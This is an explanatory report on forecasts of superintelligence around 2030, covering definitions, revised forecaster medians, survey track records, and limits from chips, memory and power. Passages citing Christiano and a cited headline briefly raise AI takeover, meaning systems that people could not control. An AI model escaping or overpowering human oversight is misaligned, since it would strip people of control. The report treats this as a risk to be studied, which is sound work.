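# Superintelligence by about 2030: the forecasts, what they assume and what could delay it

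## What counts as superintelligence and as a smooth path

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would clearly exceed the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. On stricter definitions, it would also have to outdo large organizations of experts. Nobody has built one as of December 2026. Some forecasters and some heads of AI companies expect one by the end of 2030, and a few think it could come in 2027. Others think it is decades away. These forecasts differ partly because people define superintelligence differently.

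### Where the bar sits

The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ on which people and how many tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His definition is much more demanding, since the median human could not step into a tax lawyer's job.

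Wording of this kind can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047, but for the full automation of all human occupations, which sounds like much the same thing, it was 2116. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the survey as a reason not to rely on expert opinion. The group, a small forecasting organisation known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI automating its own research, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones.

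The two milestones that matter most are the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. AI reaches the first when an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. This requires both coding ability and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The group's test is whether the system, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

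The group sets the bar for superintelligence higher still. The AI's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional. For example, if the best human were five standard deviations above the median professional, superintelligence would start at fifteen standard deviations above the median professional.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times faster. They fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools get more done, and in the extreme case a group of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one. A system that only equalled human experts across the board would fall between AGI and superintelligence on this scheme, though they grant that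 it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

Suppose a system proves theorems no mathematician could prove and writes software better than any team of engineers, but has poor judgment. It picks research questions badly, misreads what clients want, and carries on with plans that have stopped making sense. Such a system is plausible. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats of AI that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also think AI's abilities may well stay "jagged", far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

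This system is superintelligent in mathematics and programming. It would pass the AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder, which is a system that can replace a company's whole coding staff. It would fail the test for a superhuman AI researcher because it lacks research taste, and it would fall far short of both definitions of superintelligence. Getting from an automated coder to superintelligence may take years. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put a 60% chance on that step taking less than three years. Two people who agree on what this system can do could therefore date superintelligence to 2027 and 2031 because they define it differently.

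### Four events that forecasts mix up

A definition settles what has to arrive. It leaves open what "arrive" means, and forecasts run together at least four events:

- a system with the required abilities exists in a laboratory;
- AI does all of the research that goes into building better AI;
- people and companies use the system widely;
- the system changes the physical world, through new factories, medicines or machines.

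The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds grimmer milestones, including the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. A claim about superintelligence by 2030 is most naturally read as a claim about what exists in the laboratory, so ordinary daily life and employment figures in 2030 would not refute it.

Full automation of AI research could well come before superintelligence, because a superhuman AI researcher needs to be superhuman at only one kind of work. This automation matters to forecasts because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. If that process makes progress accelerate, the result is an intelligence explosion.

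The word "all" matters, though, because partial automation leaves some work to humans, and that work can limit the pace of research. OpenAI at first spoke of fully automating its research by 2028. It later expected AI to do only "a significant fraction", working with its own researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Forecasters measure partial automation by labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. An uplift of two does not double the pace of progress, because researchers who write code twice as fast still wait for their experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

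Wide use is a slower business. Alexander separates the gaps that could follow AGI and gives odds for each.

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI is plainly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year, given labs and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

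These are Alexander's own guesses, and Astral Codex Ten presents them as such. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable at most jobs to being used at most jobs, and regulation could similarly slow the spread of AI. Alexander therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. Even the last row describes only what AI would be able to do, since people would still have to give it control of the factories.

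### Medians, most likely years and conditions

A forecast spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote one number from it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The mode is the single most likely year.

The most likely year for an AI milestone tends to be earlier than the median year, because the milestone cannot happen in the past but could happen very late. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of fully automated coding at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031, although his median is 2034.

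Newspapers have confused the forecasters' most likely year with their median. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to the team's most likely year. By publication, the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved later. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the new model's central estimate with the old most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that these are different measures. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

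Many forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines leave out. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were not allowing for them. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and also called for an industry-wide pause. These positions are consistent, since the forecast describes what happens without a pause and is the reason for wanting one.

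Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one also requires an estimate of how likely the condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. The forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both forecasts, but the unconditional one is twelve percentage points lower because it includes the chance of a slowdown.

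A forecast's exact condition also affects which risks it covers. Read literally, the November forecasts should include the risk of a stock market crash or a war, because they exclude only a deliberate slowdown. A forecast for development "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves out both risks.

### Two meanings of a smooth path

A "smooth" path to superintelligence can mean that nothing interrupts progress. Funding and chip supplies continue, and each generation of models improves on the last. A derailment is an outside event or a decision that stops or delays progress that was otherwise on course. "Smooth" can also mean that superintelligence arrives without doing great harm, with people keeping control of the systems and societies coping with the change.

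In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, argued that the takeoff had already begun and would feel manageable to the people living through it. He thought people would adjust quickly, marvelling that AI can write a good paragraph and soon wondering when it will write a good novel. He expected progress to reinforce itself as AI sped up AI research, profits paid for more data centres, and robots eventually built robots. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any one person, company or country.

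The essay argues more convincingly that progress will be uninterrupted than that it will be harmless. Its main evidence that people will cope is that they coped with earlier changes, chiefly the industrial revolution. But it also describes a decade of research being done in a year or even a month, and nothing in the industrial revolution moved that fast. The first step of the essay's plan is also an unsolved research problem, and if it stays unsolved, uninterrupted progress would still lead to harm.

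Altman has since changed his position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he signed with his co-founder Greg Brockman in November 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week later, Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

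So a pause breaks the first kind of smoothness but can help the second. Small pauses are already under way. Anthropic pushed the start of training for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that this delay could grow. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), goes much further and would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

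Whether a pause helps depends on who stops and what they do with the time. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects an outright stop or pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. An unintended interruption is less desirable. For example, a war that wrecked chip factories would delay superintelligence, but it would probably leave governments less able to deal with it afterwards.

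### What has to hold

Forecasters use four main measures when they argue about pace. Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Effective compute multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the calculations triples effective compute on the same chips. Experiment compute is the share of computing power that researchers use to test new ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

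For superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2030, computing power and algorithms have to keep improving quickly, within the limits set by chips, electricity and data. AI systems have to overcome their remaining weaknesses, including poor judgment. AI has to speed up AI research substantially, and automated research then has to lead to superintelligence rather than stall for lack of experiments. Investors have to keep funding development through any financial crash, and no war or pandemic can cut off the supply of chips for long. Companies and governments must not delay superintelligence past 2030 through regulation, agreements or their response to a safety failure. For it to arrive harmlessly, developers also have to keep the systems under control and prevent their misuse. These conditions affect one another. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cause a financial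 crash, and a bad enough accident could lead to regulation, so multiplying separate estimates for each condition would not give the overall probability.

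## Who expects it when, and how earlier forecasts have fared

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward, some by years. Larger panels and surveys from before the autumn put comparable milestones around 2050. Many forecasts from 2025 have now come due, so readers can check which groups have done better so far.

### Forecasts that fall before 2030

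*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic also named early 2027 as a date for "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That date is now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define it more precisely to make it checkable.

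Altman's latest statement is even harder to check because it gives no date. Sanders reports that Altman said on a podcast in December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control it. Altman also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could get things done.

The AI Futures Project publicly revises its dates every few months. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI, which the project treats as AGI.

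| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates up to January come from the AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts. The April dates follow from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the medians about a year and a half earlier. In 2025, Lifland's dates had moved later, partly because the group corrected its forecasting model. They moved earlier in April because AI agents' coding ability was improving faster than the group had expected.

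In August the forecasts moved only slightly. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very unsure, giving a 10% chance that it would come after 2070, according to the AI Futures Project's chart. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until about 2030,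 but by November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already excels at, and that automating it would bring a great deal of progress within a single year. His milestone is close to top-expert-dominating AI and falls short of the stricter definitions of superintelligence.

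Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, used a more demanding definition of superintelligence and a shorter timeline. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers will probably need to slow the process somehow, and that there is very little chance of the transition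 looking smooth.

Zvi Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline scenario.

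These forecasts differ more than headlines about "superintelligence in 2027" suggest. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at only one in three, even without a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, but the range of probabilities they give for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything extends well below 50%.

### Panels and surveys with later dates

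In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

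Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. Without that assumption they would be later, because some respondents presumably think it might arrive after 2100 or never.

The panel gave a later date than Patel for what looks like an easier target, a 90th-percentile lawyer or engineer rather than the best one in the world, so different definitions do not explain the gap between them. Timing explains some of it, since the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had not seen that evidence either in April, when their medians were already about 2029 and 2033. The disagreement therefore predates the new evidence, which has probably widened it.

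*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers asked some when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later.

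One explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think about employers, customers and laws, while "task" makes them think about the technology. Another is that many respondents had no settled view and came up with a date on the spot. Either way, the survey shows that AI researchers disagree and are unsure, but it does not support a forecast of any particular decade.

The forecasts also change quickly. In two surveys that Grace and colleagues ran a year apart, the median answer to the question about tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

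### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason to doubt the early dates. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products. Adoption is usually the slowest step, because organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories, since owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the motors. Adoption should be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

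Events since then have mostly fitted this account of the economy. Forecasters generally expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasting, finds that they were right (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

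But slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not prevent an AI company from automating its own research. Its researchers can use a new model without waiting for customers to reorganise or regulators to approve anything. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its AI, Claude, led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel also points out that AI companies care mainly about whether a new training method works, which they can test themselves by running an experiment.

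This reply answers only part of the argument, because it does not show that laboratory research alone can produce every ability superintelligence would need. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, and more chips cannot speed up a clinical trial. Companies also pay for their chips partly with revenue from customers, so very slow adoption would eventually slow laboratory research too.

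The argument that AI is a normal technology counts against a forecast about what will exist in the laboratory only if AI research itself needs a lot of slow contact with the outside world. People who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity can reasonably disagree about whether it does.

### How recent forecasts have fared

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The table shows some of the predictions he checked, including his own.

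| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes on 80% of attempts | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
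| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd made his two benchmark forecasts as a member of a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Most other panellists expected even lower scores. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem by December 2027. Only his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

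Todd has a stake in the scoring, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which forecasts to include. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose forecasts look better. The median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a little too strong, although the larger errors in this survey were underestimates too.

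*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave 60% odds that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None did, but AI solved one nine months into 2026. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by then.

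In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared specific predictions from their *AI 2027* scenario with events and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they considered this a worse method. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

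The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up software research, the increase was only 17% of the predicted increase. A reply on the blog pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. This is a fair answer, because customers pay for systems that are useful to them, but revenue does not measure research speed, so it doesn't explain the more important shortfall. The AI Futures Project attributes part of that shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

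*AI 2027* did worse on politics and public opinion than on technology. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in people's minds, at least on the survey chosen to measure this. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group behind the scenario sees no sign of that. These errors give readers less reason to trust the scenario on how governments will respond to fast progress than on the progress itself.

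### What the record can and cannot support

Forecasters who predict next year's benchmark scores well have shown that they can judge a trend. To predict when superintelligence will arrive, they also have to judge which abilities are missing, how hard those are to build and how much faster research will go once AI does most of it. Accurate score forecasts don't test those judgments, and nobody has a record of predicting anything like superintelligence, because it would be the first of its kind.

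Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the same organisation, built the same model and study the same data, but in January 2026 their median forecasts were still four years apart. The gap comes from different assumptions about what happens later, so it would remain even if their track records on benchmarks were equally good.

Even inferring practical ability from a test score can lead to errors in either direction. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, which is one reason his 7% was so far off. In software research, however, benchmark scores seem to have risen faster than AI's help to researchers.

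The successes are also fewer than they look. By Todd's account, many early-2025 forecasts depended on whether progress would continue at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower trend. His own forecasts often fell halfway between the two. The faster pace continued, so forecasters who expected this were right about mathematics, programming and revenue. Because all three results depended on the same trend, they are closer to one correct forecast than to three. That still counts, but it does not show that these forecasters would notice if the trend were about to end.

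Todd's scoring doesn't establish how much to correct the median of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Superforecasters' predictions about revenue were at least five months too late, and AI researchers' predictions about the mathematics problem were almost 28 years too late. Both errors suggest that the true date is earlier than 2047, but subtracting the first would barely change the median, and subtracting the second would move it to about 2019, which has already passed.

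Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, because the prospect of superintelligence helps them raise money and hire researchers. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else, so the AI Futures Project gives a little weight to the optimism of the companies' researchers. If nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do is at least weak evidence for it.

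Todd's rule of thumb leaves a wide range of dates for longer forecasts. Events that leaders expected in six months took up to three times as long. If the same were true of a five-year prediction made in April 2025, it would come true between 2030 and 2040. Todd based the rule on short-range predictions, so it may not hold for longer ones.

The November forecasts are also not independent of one another. Patel, Christiano, and Lifland and colleagues all cite METR's report, and Patel and Christiano also cite the recent run of mathematical results. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Three days after publishing the essay, Patel released his interview with Christiano. The next day, the Swedish academic Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had given him further reason to shorten his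 own timelines (Häggström, 2026).

Some forecasters try to limit this effect. *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains in a footnote that its writer usually states probabilities close to those he would hold without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". In these, each person moves towards the group's view and the group then treats the move as new support. Other forecasters defer openly. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that Kokotajlo based his August estimate of how fast AI's help with coding was growing partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher.

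Forecasters who talk to each other can still be right, and Mowshowitz thinks most of them were just late. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and forecasters should not have needed METR to believe them. If so, forecasters suddenly agreed in November because they finally took old evidence seriously. But the three forecasts rest largely on one report about one company, so they are not independent, and an error in that report would weaken all three.

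## Growth in computing power and algorithms, and its physical limits

Forecasts of superintelligence before 2030 mostly assume that the computing power and research effort behind AI will keep growing for several more years at close to their recent pace. Both depend on things that take years to build or train, including chip factories, power stations and researchers. Analysts have much better data on these inputs than on when superintelligence will arrive.

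### How computing power becomes ability

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an 80,000 Hours article that Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, traces recent progress to four methods. The oldest is pretraining, in which a neural network predicts a missing piece of text. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the right answer becomes more likely. This happens trillions of times. With more computing power, developers can use more parameters and more text. In the past, each tenfold increase in training compute brought a fairly steady gain on many tests, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Growth in pretraining has slowed somewhat as companies found better uses for extra chips. It still seems to work, since a larger pretraining run is the leading explanation for the unusual strength of Anthropic's Mythos model.

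The use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers grew rapidly in 2024. Developers give a model a maths puzzle, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust its parameters to make reasoning that led to the correct answer more likely. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer. In late 2024, o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 70%.

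Part of that leap came from growth that companies cannot repeat. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so they could scale it up very quickly. It now uses most of the training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

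Models also do better when they write more reasoning before they answer. The models that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 produced over 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute would need more than 600 years without sleep to produce that many.

Finally, developers wrap models in software, often called scaffolding, that lets them act over many steps. Scaffolding gives the model tools, a memory and a loop for planning, acting, checking the result and revising the plan. Because errors accumulate over a long task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task only 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the underlying model can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one, which helps explain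 why progress can look sudden.

All four methods draw on the same supply of chips. Todd expects at least one new method by 2030, since researchers have found one every year or two, but it would also need chips.

### Effective compute, compounded to 2030

Genewein and colleagues estimate growth in effective compute from three factors. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Researchers have measured this by, for example, working out how little computation it now takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The three factors multiply:

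1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year. They expect roughly thousandfold growth by the end of the decade if nothing slows it, but growth at that rate would take only three years to reach a thousandfold. The four years from now to the end of 2030 would give 10,000-fold growth, or about 16,000-fold without the rounding.

Each factor is uncertain. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the 3.75-fold implied by the hardware and spending figures. Todd thinks a shortage of chipmaking machines could hold growth to about 1.5-fold a year from 2029. The table shows the effect of these differences by the end of 2030.

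| Assumption | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, improvement per year | Effective compute at the end of 2030, as a multiple of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' factors | 3.75 | 3 | about 16,000 |
| The same, with faster algorithmic progress | 3.75 | 6 | about 260,000 |
| Computing power grows like recent chip sales | 2.5 | 3 | about 3,200 |
| The same, with a chip slowdown from 2029 | 2.5, then 1.5 | 3 | about 1,100 |

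The highest result is more than 200 times the lowest. But scaling laws are expressed in tenfold steps, and the results range from about three steps to about five and a half. Effective compute grew by about five and a half steps between GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs, and GPT-4 in 2023.

A chip slowdown in 2029 would subtract less than half a step by the end of 2030, while doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would add more than a full step. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters more over this period than uncertainty about chip factories. But algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas.

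Ability may not grow in proportion to effective compute. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, a thousandfold increase brings three such gains. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute new methods need to match older models' results, and methods that do this may not achieve new results. Companies will also use some of the extra computing power to serve more customers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that ability could grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially. They note that improvement on many benchmarks has recently accelerated, which counts against the most pessimistic view.

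Even if AI gained no new abilities, its existing ones would become much cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a project that needs $1 million of computing today would cost about $4,000 by the end of 2030.

### Chips and memory

The growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is slower than in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia's chips.

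Some past gains in chip speed will be hard to repeat. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4. That leaves little or no room to go lower, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than the 1.5-fold that Genewein and colleagues use.

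Making an AI chip takes several companies. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic, the part that does the arithmetic, on silicon wafers. For this it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic at high speed. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Because most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, a war there could also cut output sharply.

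Packaging was the slowest step in making AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the four leading US chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded in response, and the shortage eased. Industry estimates that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

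Memory then became the main constraint. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Logic could be next, but the sources disagree about how soon. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and other products used the rest. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI chips already took up around half of the most advanced capacity. AI's share probably did not more than quadruple in less than a year, so he may mean a narrower set of factories.

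The difference matters because AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers only until they have nearly all of them. An 11% share could double three times before reaching that limit, compared with once for a 50% share. Epoch AI's figure is easier to check because it is based on TSMC's revenue, wafer prices and chip sizes. But Epoch AI expects the supply of logic chips to become a more serious bottleneck in the next few years.

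After that, growth would depend on new factories, which need ASML's machines. Todd suggests that even if ASML made as many machines as it could, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). He estimates that progress would slow, so that what used to take two years would take three to five. This range is consistent with computing power having previously grown threefold a year. The same progress would take about three years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and about five if only computing power counted.

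### Electricity, building sites and neighbours

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that those in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. That is about a fifth of the country's average power generation in 2023.

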